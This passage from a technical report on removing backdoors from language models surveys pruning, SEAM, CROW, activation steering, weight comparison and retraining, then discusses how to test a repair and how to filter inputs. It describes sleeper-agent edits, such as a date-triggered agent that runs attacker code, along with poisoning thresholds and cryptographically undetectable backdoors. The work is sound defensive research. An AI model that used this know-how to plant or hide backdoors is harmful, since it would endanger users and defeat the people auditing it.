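Auditors who have only an anomaly in the weights can't plant a backdoor whose aim matches that of the unknown one, or write examples of the bad response for targeted LAT or BEEAR. Any repair they try has to rely on a general difference between how backdoors and the rest of a model work internally. Researchers have proposed several such differences, but auditors can't check whether any of them holds for their backdoor without the trigger, so they also have to consider replacing the model.

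### Cutting out what clean text doesn't use

The oldest idea is that a backdoor sits in neurons, the computing units inside each layer, that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg used this idea in 2018 to develop fine-pruning for image classifiers. They ran clean pictures through the network, deleted the neurons that responded least, and fine-tuned the rest on clean data. The fine-tuning repairs damage from the deletions and can also weaken backdoors that share neurons with the normal task. Auditors need the weights and some clean data, but no knowledge of the backdoor.

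Inactive neurons are weaker evidence of a backdoor in a language model, because a small set of clean prompts won't use many of the model's skills. A neuron that is inactive on a few hundred coding requests may belong to a backdoor, or it may help with an obscure programming language. Tests on language models often use a cruder form of pruning that deletes the smallest weights, which has done poorly, as the comparison below shows.

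Hernandez (2024), in *If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It*, left the weights unchanged and inserted a filter between two layers of GPT-2, a small early language model. The filter was a narrow linear layer that all activations had to pass through. Hernandez trained it on about 30,000 tokens of clean text, hoping it would learn to keep the information used to process ordinary text and drop whatever carried the trigger's signal. Before filtering, three triggers produced their planted gibberish word for word 92 to 96 percent of the time. With the filter, the rate was still 50 to 57 percent, averaged over 58 experiments that varied the filter's width and position. Hernandez estimated that the gibberish disappeared in perhaps a tenth of cases. In some of those, the model produced other nonsense, such as the word "Sadly" repeated until it reached the length limit.

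Two other triggers had almost never worked to begin with. When Hernandez added random noise to the activations, the gibberish tied to them sometimes appeared, so the model had learned those backdoors anyway.

### Forgetting everything, then restoring the skill

SEAM, whose name comes from "selective amnesia", relies on clean data supporting the normal task but not the backdoor. It has two stages:

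1. The auditors train a classifier on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and any backdoor.
2. They then train it on clean examples with correct labels. The normal task comes back, but nothing in these examples teaches the backdoor again.

Auditors need the weights and correctly labeled clean data. For a classifier that sorts road signs into a few dozen types, a small set of examples can cover the whole task. No small set can cover everything a general language model does. If the company with the coding model made it forget everything, clean coding examples might restore common tasks, but they would not restore everything the model had learned from trillions of words. The company would have to stop the forgetting early, and then it couldn't tell whether the backdoor was gone.

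The second stage of SEAM is also similar to the step that undid the pirate repair on Llama. SEAM might do better, though, because training on random labels is much harsher than pirate training.

### Keeping successive layers consistent

*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025), short for Internal Consistency Regularization, compared activations in neighboring layers of Llama-2-7B and found that they normally change smoothly from layer to layer. In a backdoored model, the trigger caused abrupt jumps, especially in the early and middle layers. The same trigger had little effect on a model without the backdoor.

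Let $H_t^{(l)}$ be the activations for token $t$ after layer $l$, in a model with $N$ layers and a text of $T$ tokens. The consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

It is low when each layer leaves the direction of the activations almost unchanged. CROW can't measure the jumps that the real trigger causes, so it creates a disturbance of its own:

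1. It runs a clean example through the model and computes $L_{\text{cons}}$.
2. It shifts the numbers that represent the input words, $H^{(0)}$, by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that makes the layers less consistent:
$$H^{(0)}_{\text{adv}} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}} L_{\text{cons}}\big)$$
3. It runs the shifted example and computes the consistency loss again, now written $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
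4. It changes the weights to lower $L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary training loss on clean text and $\alpha$ sets how much consistency counts.

Min and colleagues justify this by treating a trigger as a small change $\delta H^{(0)}$ in the input that grows on its way through the model. If $J^{(k)}$ describes how layer $k$ stretches small changes, the change after layer $l$ is roughly

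$$\delta H^{(l)} \approx J^{(l)} \cdots J^{(2)} J^{(1)}\,\delta H^{(0)}$$

If each of 32 layers enlarged the change by a fifth, the change would grow to about 340 times its original size. Training for consistency pushes each layer's growth factor toward one, so the change stays small. But normal language depends on small changes having large effects. Adding "not" to a request should alter the answer completely, and a model with overly consistent layers might miss the word. When Min and colleagues increased $\epsilon$ beyond 0.5, the backdoor did not weaken much more, and the quality of the answers could fall.

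The researchers tested CROW on backdoors they planted with 500 poisoned examples in a set of 52,000. One group skewed the sentiment of the model's answers, and another made the model refuse harmless requests. Each figure below is the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, averaged over five ways of building the backdoor.

| Model | Hidden behavior | No defense | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantization | CROW |
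|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Skewed sentiment | 33.2 | 10.2 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refusal | 84.1 | 66.4 | 63.4 | 39.5 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | Skewed sentiment | 57.2 | 30.3 | 54.5 | 51.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | Refusal | 90.1 | 63.0 | 66.6 | 65.5 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Skewed sentiment | 53.3 | 42.5 | 17.9 | 56.0 | 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal | 85.3 | 78.4 | 58.1 | 83.3 | 1.7 |

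(Min and colleagues print 92.1 as the undefended average for refusal in Llama-2-7B, but their five rates average 84.1.)

CROW used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one A100 graphics processor. It requires access to the weights, but not the trigger, a description of the behavior or a clean reference model. Its effect on helpfulness, as measured by MT-Bench, varied. After the repair of one sentiment backdoor, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 2.72 to 3.80, while Mistral's fell from 5.18 to 4.54.

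These are excellent results for a method that uses so little information, although it worked less well on some backdoors than the averages suggest. A backdoor with a composite trigger still made Llama-2-13B refuse on 25 percent of triggered prompts. Another still made Llama-2-7B refuse on 19.6 percent, until the researchers raised $\alpha$ by one and the rate fell below 3 percent. They knew the original setting was too weak only because they had the trigger. Poor settings may also explain why every backdoor in Iwahana and colleagues' comparison still worked on at least 75 percent of requests after CROW was applied. However, the hidden behavior there was compliance with harmful requests, which Min and colleagues' main tests did not include.

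CROW also did well on two models built for writing code, where the backdoor inserted a line that printed the word "pwned". The backdoor's ASR fell to 0.9 percent in the smaller model, and from 73 to 3 percent in the larger one. That line is the same every time and is unrelated to the program around it. An unsafe database query fits the surrounding code, so it may not disturb the layers in the same way. The company with the coding model could still try CROW, because it takes little compute.

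### Predicting the repair from other models

Tele-LoRA starts from other models whose backdoors are known, so researchers can repair them. They then train a separate network to predict each repair from the model's activations on clean text. Given a suspect model's activations on the same kind of text, the network outputs a corrective LoRA.

Auditors need only the suspect model's weights and some clean text to use the finished network, but the people who train it must build or collect many backdoored models and know the trigger of each. The method can work only if the activations on clean text hold some trace of the backdoor, and if that trace means the same thing in the suspect model as in the training collection. A deliberately planted insult and a security flaw that a model picked up by accident may have little in common. In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues found that methods developed for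 one kind of AI often failed on another and needed significant rework.

### Steering 16 models away from their backdoors

Auditors can also use activation steering, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activations $h$ at some layer whenever the model runs. The next layer then receives $h + c\,v$, where $c$ sets the strength. If some direction represented "about to misbehave" in all models, steering against it would disable any backdoor, whatever its trigger or aim.

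In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 backdoored models of up to 8 billion parameters. They had in mind "abliterated" models, open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the repository Hugging Face have the word in their names, mostly uploaded by individuals. A user cannot easily tell whether the person who removed the refusals also added a backdoor.

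The general steering direction came from six questions that Anthropic researchers had used to build a probe, a simple classifier that detects sleeper agents from their activations. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but the method was meant for people who don't know the trigger.

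A direction can indicate whether a model is about to misbehave without helping to cause the misbehavior. The result doesn't rule out a better general direction, but it is evidence against taking one from a detector. Harabor et al. also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Sheshadri et al. and Li et al. relied on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so their repairs may have done more damage than the scores indicate.

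### What comparing weights can reveal

Auditors who have a trusted earlier version of the model can check what has changed. This comparison is especially useful for a kind of backdoor that Microsoft described in research published on November 10, 2026. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the edited agent passes ordinary tests and that, in one example, a change of date made it download and run an attacker's code. The attacker doesn't need to retrain the model but does need access to the stored weights, for instance through a compromised account. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

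The full paper, *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), tests whether anyone could spot such edits without the original weights. The researchers assembled 114 edited variants of three base models and 103 unedited models. They gave each model's files to two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each audit could take up to two hours, and the systems got no hint about the trigger, behavior or location of any edit.

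| Auditor | Model's true state | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra flagged 83 edited models and only one clean model, and a flag from either system was strong evidence. A verdict of "clean" was much weaker evidence, since 47 of the 143 models Opus classified as clean had a backdoor.

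The researchers then built a statistical detector based on weight patterns that are unusual for a neuron in its layer, some of which they had learned from the AI systems' audits. On 66 models held out for testing, it caught 32 of the 35 edited ones and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones. If one model in 100 on a public repository carried such an edit, more than nine in ten of the models flagged at these error rates would be clean. The detector would be more useful to auditors who already have reason to suspect a particular model. The edited models in the training and test sets came from the same three base models and the same family of edits, so the detector might miss more edits of other kinds or in other models.

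Auditors who have the original weights can compare them with the current ones instead of judging which weights look unusual. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas these edits make large changes to a few weight vectors. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, as saying that reliable detection requires comparison with the unmodified weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. If the comparison found a few altered neurons, auditors could in principle undo the edit by restoring the original values, without learning the trigger or the behavior.

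That repair works only when the tampering is this concentrated. A company that fine-tuned its coding model on poisoned data would find small changes throughout the weights, most of them from legitimate examples. Some newer methods try to interpret such changes. WeightWatch, the method in *Watch the Weights* (2025), looks for behaviors that fine-tuning added to an open-weight model, without access to the fine-tuning data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version and found that the differences helped an auditor discover hidden behaviors. Their test models included some with planted backdoors. Even if such a method doesn't repair anything, auditors could use it to identify the hidden behavior, then apply targeted LAT or plant a backdoor with a matching aim.

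Comparing two copies of a model also cannot reveal a backdoor that both contain. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends cryptographically signed records of a model's origin and later fine-tuning, so that anyone who receives the files can check who signed the model and whether it has changed since. But if the developer had already trained on poisoned documents before signing, the model would contain the backdoor and still pass the check.

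### Going back to an earlier copy

IARPA added repair to the TrojAI program in 2022, hoping that organizations could then deploy models that somebody had tampered with. By the end of the program, Reese and colleagues reported that repairs could reduce the threat, but that defenders could not be certain a repaired model was clean. Replacing the model avoids this problem if the replacement never had the backdoor.

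If somebody altered the stored files, the company can restore a trusted copy and close off the access the attacker used. If the contamination came from the company's own fine-tuning, it can return to the model it started from and repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect data. Both are fairly inexpensive and can be done without knowing the trigger or the behavior, but the company does need to know that the copy it goes back to is older than the contamination.

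Testing an earlier copy of the model won't establish that it is clean, because it can contain a backdoor that doesn't work yet, as Hu and colleagues' models did before supervised fine-tuning. If their agents' developer had gone back to the pretrained copy, tested it, found nothing and repeated the same clean fine-tuning, the backdoor would have come back. In Sanderson and colleagues' work, later poisoning worked only because of what earlier poisoning had left behind, so an auditor who found the later poison and returned to the copy just before it would keep the effects of the earlier poisoning.

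Developers therefore have to use records of which data went into the model, and when, to choose which earlier copy to restore. If those records are missing, or the contamination could have happened at any stage, the safest option is to retrain from scratch.

### Retraining on screened data

A new model trained from random weights starts without a backdoor, and whether it acquires one depends on the data. Retraining on the same data would probably reproduce the problem, so the company or its developer must first find and remove whatever caused it.

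Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a backdoor to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant instead, a larger corpus offers no protection and makes the poison harder to find.

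Even imperfect screening forces an attacker to plant more documents. If a filter catches 90 percent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant about 2,500, and if it catches 99 percent, the attacker must plant 25,000. Developers can also tolerate losing a lot of innocent text. But auditors who know neither the trigger nor the behavior don't know what the filter should look for. A filter for strange or hostile text would miss Hu and colleagues' most effective poisoned documents, which looked like ordinary technical documentation. Auditors could drop whole sources, such as everything from one contributor or everything collected after a certain date, if the records give them a reason to suspect one.

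Screening out a few bad documents can't always fix a behavior that the model learned by accident. The Qwen model that tried to upload a file may have learned to do so in training environments that nobody had cleaned up properly. If so, Alibaba would have to correct those environments, rather than screen documents, before training again. A coding model can also learn unsafe habits from thousands of honest but careless programmers. The developer would then have no small set of poisoned examples to find, and would need to check the security of the code throughout the training data.

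Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token. Hu and colleagues' largest model had 4 billion parameters and saw 100 billion tokens, so pretraining it took about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. A single A100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would need more than 5,000 hours to do this, while CROW took less than four minutes on models up to three times the size. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, required about 300 times as many operations as Hu and colleagues' model. Few companies that download a model could afford to recreate it, even if its developer had published the data.

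### Distilling into another model

Distillation is cheaper than training a new model from scratch. The company has the suspect model (the teacher) answer a large set of prompts, then trains a model it trusts more (the student) on those answers. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so a backdoor can pass to it only through the text of those answers.

On prompts without the trigger, the teacher behaves normally and the student gets no bad examples. But if the trigger is as common as a date, some prompts will contain it, and the teacher will write flawed code for the student to copy. The company with the coding model could run every answer through a vulnerability checker and discard those that fail, but auditors who don't know what the hidden behavior is wouldn't know what to check for.

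Filtering the distillation data may not be enough. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) describes experiments by Conmy in which distillation passed on negative emotion, a tendency toward blackmail in agents, and political censorship. These traits could still transfer after documents that obviously displayed them were removed. Text that looks harmless can evidently carry some information about the model that wrote it.

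These traits were general tendencies. A backdoor that appears only with a rare trigger may be harder to pass on through answers to clean prompts, and Conmy's results don't show whether it is. They do show that reading the teacher's answers and finding nothing wrong is not enough. Rosser and colleagues developed GradDiff, a method that can identify a poisoned trait in training data without labeled examples. They tested it on datasets whose poisoned and clean versions were both available. If it also works on data of unknown origin, auditors could use it to screen a teacher's output.

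The company could also switch to a model from another developer. This is probably the most practical option for someone who downloaded Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and has no trusted earlier copy. Switching removes a fault specific to that model or its developer's training environments, but the new model may share a fault that came from public text, since developers collect much of the same text from the internet. The company can't rely on a scan to choose between candidates. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* introduces a benchmark covering many kinds of attack, including one designed to escape detection, and finds that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor itself. A new model with a documented history and no known incident is a better choice than one that has already misbehaved, but the company would be relying on that record rather than on a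 test the model had passed.

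## How can anyone tell whether removal worked?

Researchers usually test a repair by giving the repaired model the trigger and counting how often the hidden behavior still appears. The company with the coding model doesn't know the trigger, so it needs other evidence.

### TrojAI's fidelity score

TrojAI ranked repairs by a single number called fidelity. For language models, Reese and colleagues define it as

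$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{MMLU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{MMLU}_{\text{before}}}$$

Fidelity is the proportional fall in the attack success rate (ASR) multiplied by the share of the model's MMLU score that remains after the repair. Suppose a repair cuts the ASR from 90 to 9 percent and the MMLU score from 60 to 57 percent. Its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, even though the behavior still appears on 9 percent of triggered inputs. Another repair could eliminate the behavior, lower the MMLU score from 60 to 51.3 percent and have the same fidelity.

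Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard from the program's language-model repair round. The best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average attack success rate of 66 percent. Another entry scored 0.30 even though its repaired models averaged 25 percent on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four answers. A model that only guesses still keeps a good part of its original MMLU score, so the fidelity formula gives some credit even when a repair reduces the model to guessing.

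Without the trigger, the company can calculate only the second fraction, but it can test what that fraction measures more thoroughly than one benchmark allows. Kim and colleagues, for instance, separately measured general abilities, safety and changes in the distribution of outputs, all of which can be measured without a trigger.

### When a low ASR hides a broken model

Attack success rate (ASR) can mislead even researchers who know the trigger. One researcher repeated two published removal methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both models had a backdoor that made them answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". One method switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. The other builds a vector from those heads' activations and subtracts it at one layer. ASR counts an attack as successful only if the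 answer contains that exact refusal.

The researcher instead had a language model sort the answers to 256 triggered prompts into good, strange, wrong and refused. Strange answers were suitable but contained small errors or something irrelevant. Switching off attention heads in Llama had seemed to reduce the attack's success by about 30 percent. But 58 of the 256 answers were refusals in different wording, such as "We are sorry", and once the researcher counted all refusals, the reduction was only 1 percent.

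To compare the vector method with its published results, the researcher defined a behavioral attack success rate, or BASR:

$$\text{BASR} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{after}}}{G_{\text{expected}}}$$

Here $G_{\text{after}}$ is the share of good answers on triggered prompts after the repair, and $G_{\text{expected}}$ is the share the model gives when no trigger is present. A fully recovered model has a BASR of 0, even if some of its answers were always poor. Llama gave good answers to 30.5 percent of triggered prompts after the repair, compared with an expected 65.6 percent, so its BASR was 53.6 percent. This was a 46 percent reduction from 100 percent before the repair, compared with a 95 percent reduction by the standard measure. For Qwen, the reduction was 28 percent by BASR and 75 percent by the standard measure.

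Even the 46 percent depends on choosing the right layer. Anyone who tuned the method by ASR would have subtracted the vector at layer 20, where Llama gave about a tenth as many good answers as it did at layer 11.

BASR can't distinguish a surviving backdoor from damage from the repair, because both reduce the number of good answers. An auditor would want to know which one caused the drop, since a surviving backdoor calls for more treatment and a damaged model calls for less. The experiment covered only one refusal backdoor in two fairly small models, so the gap between the two measures may be smaller for other behaviors.

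The company could use the same sorting on ordinary requests. With two attention heads switched off, Qwen already gave fewer good answers to prompts without the trigger, but the backdoor still worked on 99 percent of prompts with it. Sorting would reveal that kind of damage, but not whether the repair had weakened the backdoor.

ASR can also exaggerate how much of a backdoor is left. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that write by filling in blanks instead of adding one token after another. One of them, LLaDA, had a backdoor that led it to comply with 89 percent of harmful requests containing the trigger, compared with 18 percent of the same requests without it. The 18 percent came from imperfect refusals, so perfect removal would still leave an ASR of about 18 percent.

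### What a million clean prompts can establish

The other models in that work, backdoored with the same family of attacks, misbehaved on 87 to 100 percent of prompts with the trigger and on at most 4 percent of the same prompts without it, so testing on clean prompts reveals little about the backdoor.

Suppose the repaired coding model handles $n$ randomly chosen prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate on such prompts is $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5 percent of the time satisfies

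$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to 1934 and notes that demonstrating a very small failure rate takes a very large number of trials.

If a million prompts produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore at most about three in a million, with 95 percent confidence. But if the trigger occurs in one prompt in a billion, the test has only a 0.1 percent chance of including it, so the result would almost certainly have been the same if the repair had done nothing. The company would need about three billion prompts for a 95 percent chance of including the trigger.

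More generally, let $f$ be the share of ordinary prompts that contain the trigger and $a$ the ASR after the repair. If the model fails only when the trigger is present, its failure rate on ordinary prompts is $fa$, and a clean test shows that

$$a \lesssim \frac{3}{nf}$$

If the trigger occurs in one test prompt in 10,000, a million test prompts without a failure limit the ASR to about 3 percent. If it occurs in one in a billion, the formula gives a limit of 3,000, which is useless because the ASR can't exceed 1. The company can't tell which case it is in because it doesn't know $f$. However rare the trigger is in testing, an attacker who knows it can put it in every prompt.

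Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that, in safety tests generally, a clean result on prompts from one source places no limit on failures with prompts from another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. A large set of prompts can also provide less information than its size suggests. If auditors write 25 versions of each prompt and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 prompts in total provide only about as much information as 294 independent ones. The loss can be worse for a hidden trigger, because rewording a request that lacks the trigger may never introduce it.

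Passing a test is much stronger evidence of removal when the trigger is common. Kaur calculates that a model that fails on one prompt in 100 has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 prompts in a row. A few thousand varied requests could therefore rule out an accidental trigger such as a popular programming library, if the requests include it about as often as real ones do.

### Using planted backdoors as a control

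The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how likely the test was to detect the problem if it was still there. Suppose a search for hidden behavior succeeds on 90 percent of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of clean ones. If the search finds nothing in the repaired model, the odds that a backdoor remains fall ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, that result provides about as much evidence as 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure, when the benchmark has to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000.

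The 90 percent figure has to come from a positive control, a model known to have the problem. Auditors can make one by having one team plant a backdoor in a copy of the suspect model. A second team then searches for it without knowing the trigger, and they repeat this with different backdoors and with clean models. If the searchers usually miss the planted backdoors, finding nothing in the repaired model is weak evidence that removal worked.

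Even if the auditors usually find the planted backdoors, the control probably overstates their chance of finding the unknown one. At least one search has already failed to find its trigger, so it is probably harder to find than the planted ones.

The company could also test the repair itself by planting several backdoors in a copy of the coding model, applying the repair without using their triggers, and measuring each backdoor's ASR before and after. If they survive, the repair is probably too weak, perhaps because the learning rate is too low. If they disappear, the repair can remove backdoors like those, but it won't reliably remove others. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a document-search model in which unlearning cut a planted backdoor's success from 100 percent to zero while the original backdoor persisted. Planted backdoors may also be easier to remove because auditors train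 them in for only a few minutes, whereas the unknown one may date from pretraining.

### Searching and scanning again

After the repair, auditors can repeat the activation search from latent adversarial training and see whether it now takes a larger disturbance to make the model misbehave. If a small disturbance still works, the repair has not made the model robust. Needing a larger one is encouraging, but a strong enough disturbance can make even a clean model write flawed code.

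Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) ran into a version of this problem in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* when they searched for small changes to images that would reactivate a backdoor in repaired image classifiers. At first, the changes also fooled classifiers that had never had the backdoor, so they had to penalize that effect during the search. Auditors would likewise need to compare the repaired coding model with a similar model they trust.

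Finding a distinct backdoor signal in a model's activations is also hard. In the TrojAI program, Reese and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many narrower features, on a language model with a known trigger word, "playfully". The active features differed between triggered and ordinary text, but similar differences appeared between harmless texts. The researchers could not conclude that the method had learned a feature for the trojan, even though they knew the trigger.

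Running a backdoor detector again after a repair may miss a backdoor that the repair only weakened. In one TrojAI round, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean language models from ones whose backdoors had an attack success rate above 95 percent. When the researchers tried these detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, performance varied widely and was, at worst, close to random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, most detectors lost little accuracy on weaker backdoors. The weak backdoors in both tests were weak from the start, not left over from a repair. Still, a positive scan after a repair is worth investigating, while a negative one could mean that the backdoor has only become too weak for the detector to find.

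### Training further to see what comes back

A suppressed behavior can return with more training, as it did in the pirate experiments, so auditors might train a copy of the repaired model further and check whether the behavior returns. Min, Qin and colleagues developed a version of this test for image classifiers. They trained repaired classifiers for five more rounds on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger and the attacker's label. Two leading repair methods had reduced the ASR to very low levels, but this brief training raised it by about 82 and 85 percentage points on average.

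Classifiers that had never had the backdoor kept a low attack success rate (ASR) after the same training, so the repaired ones must have retained something from before the repair. The ASR also stayed low in classifiers repaired with the real trigger and correct labels. Min, Qin and colleagues found that this repair moved the weights further from the backdoored model, along the path by which retraining would bring the backdoor back. They designed Path-Aware Minimization to imitate this repair with reconstructed triggers, and it resisted their retraining test much better.

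Auditors without any triggered examples can't run the test in this form. If they train the repaired coding model on ordinary code and the backdoor returns, they won't see it, because they still don't know the trigger. They could instead train the model on flawed code without the trigger and measure how quickly it learns the flaw. Any coding model can learn to write flawed code, so they would have to compare its speed with that of a clean model. Faster learning would be suspicious, but slow learning wouldn't show that the link between the trigger and the flaw was gone.

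Poisoned examples are the closest substitute for knowing the trigger. Auditors who have them can keep some out of the repair and use the full requests as a test, since those contain the trigger even if no one can identify it. By counting the flawed answers, auditors can measure a real attack success rate (ASR) before the repair, after it, and after further training. However, the model may have memorized those particular requests, and the test doesn't cover forms of the trigger that aren't in the examples.

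### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The TrojAI team concluded that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean, even though the team had planted the backdoors in its test models and knew every trigger. Reese and colleagues add that most defenses rely on rules of thumb that adaptive attackers can easily break, and they call for methods with mathematical guarantees. Cryptography limits how general such guarantees can be.

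*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one.

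One way to hide a backdoor works against clients who can only query the model. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A dishonest company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works for any classifier, assuming that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. The construction does not hide the signature check from someone who inspects the weights.

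The other result holds even if the client can inspect all the weights and the training data, but only for certain networks with a single hidden layer. One such network classifies an input $x$ by

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

An honest trainer chooses the vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws the random values from a different distribution that has a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classification. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

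If the assumptions behind these results hold, no test can certify every clean model and reject every backdoored one. Further training might not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves it unchanged. However, an auditor would probably notice that training had no effect, which would be suspicious.

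Later work has extended the theory but hasn't brought it much closer to the company's situation. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that even unlimited computing power would barely help a detector find backdoors in certain deep networks. These networks need a fixed random first layer and tight limits on how much the later layers stretch or shrink differences. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce almost the same output, rather than switching on a hidden behavior. Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss an earlier extension to language models, which depends on cryptographic tools that are still far from practical.

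The theorems concern a trainer who deliberately hides a key, usually by tampering with the model or with its random numbers, so they don't imply that accidental or crude backdoors are undetectable. An attacker who only slips documents into the training data has much less control, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) has since proved a related limit on poisoning. If the trigger rule enters the model only through the labels on poisoned data, the training process must have learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with the model's weights and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn it too. Kaneko tested this with secret rules for sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, attackers' models followed it with 86 to 94 percent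 accuracy on new sequences, and defenders' models recognized it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 positions with secret weights, neither did better than chance.

The proof assumes that the defender already has triggered examples, which the company with the coding model lacks. Existing search methods can sometimes supply them. Kaneko used one to generate likely triggers and used the backdoored model's responses to label them. This usually worked for triggers that required up to eight separate strings, but most attempts failed at ten. However, the hidden response was always the same known sentence, unlike flawed code.

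A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that defenders can sometimes weaken or eliminate a backdoor's effect using only the model's inputs and outputs, without first establishing that the backdoor exists. Their approach draws on problems where the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for other, randomly chosen inputs, so a defender need not trust the model's response to a suspicious input. This requires the correct answers to have the right mathematical structure, and a task such as writing a login form has no obvious structure of that kind.

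## Can the inputs be filtered so that the trigger never takes effect?

A filter is meant to keep the trigger from reaching the model, but it leaves the backdoor in the weights. Even a company that rents access to the model through a developer's servers can use one, because it controls the text it sends. The filter has to work on every request for as long as the model is in use.

A filter can reject suspicious inputs or rewrite every input. To reject inputs without knowing the trigger, auditors need some other sign that it is present, as well as clean examples that show how much ordinary inputs vary. Rewriting is meant to destroy the trigger while leaving the request intact, but whether it does depends on what the trigger is.

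### Rejecting inputs that affect the model strangely

In the TrojAI program, two related methods called DUBIOUS and DBMAP compared each input's effect on the model with the effect of clean examples. Reese and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The auditors alter a set of clean examples in many ways and record statistics about the model's outputs, such as the score it gives each category. These statistics mark out a range of normal responses.
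2. When a new input arrives, the filter computes the same statistics for it.
3. If the result differs enough from the normal range, the filter rejects the input.

The procedure works with any type of model or data. It is more accurate when its designers assume something about the trigger, for instance that it is a color filter over the whole picture rather than a pasted shape. Auditors who know nothing about the trigger have to use the less accurate general version.

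*Probe before You Talk* (2025) presents a filter for language models that stop refusing harmful requests when a prompt contains a trigger. The filter joins each incoming prompt to a fixed harmful request, called a probe, which the model normally refuses. An ordinary prompt hardly changes the response to the probe, but a triggered prompt makes a refusal much less likely. When the trigger was a word, a phrase or a longer text, the filter caught every triggered prompt at a threshold that wrongly rejected 5 percent of clean ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, the filter would reject about 500 clean prompts at that threshold for each triggered one it stopped.

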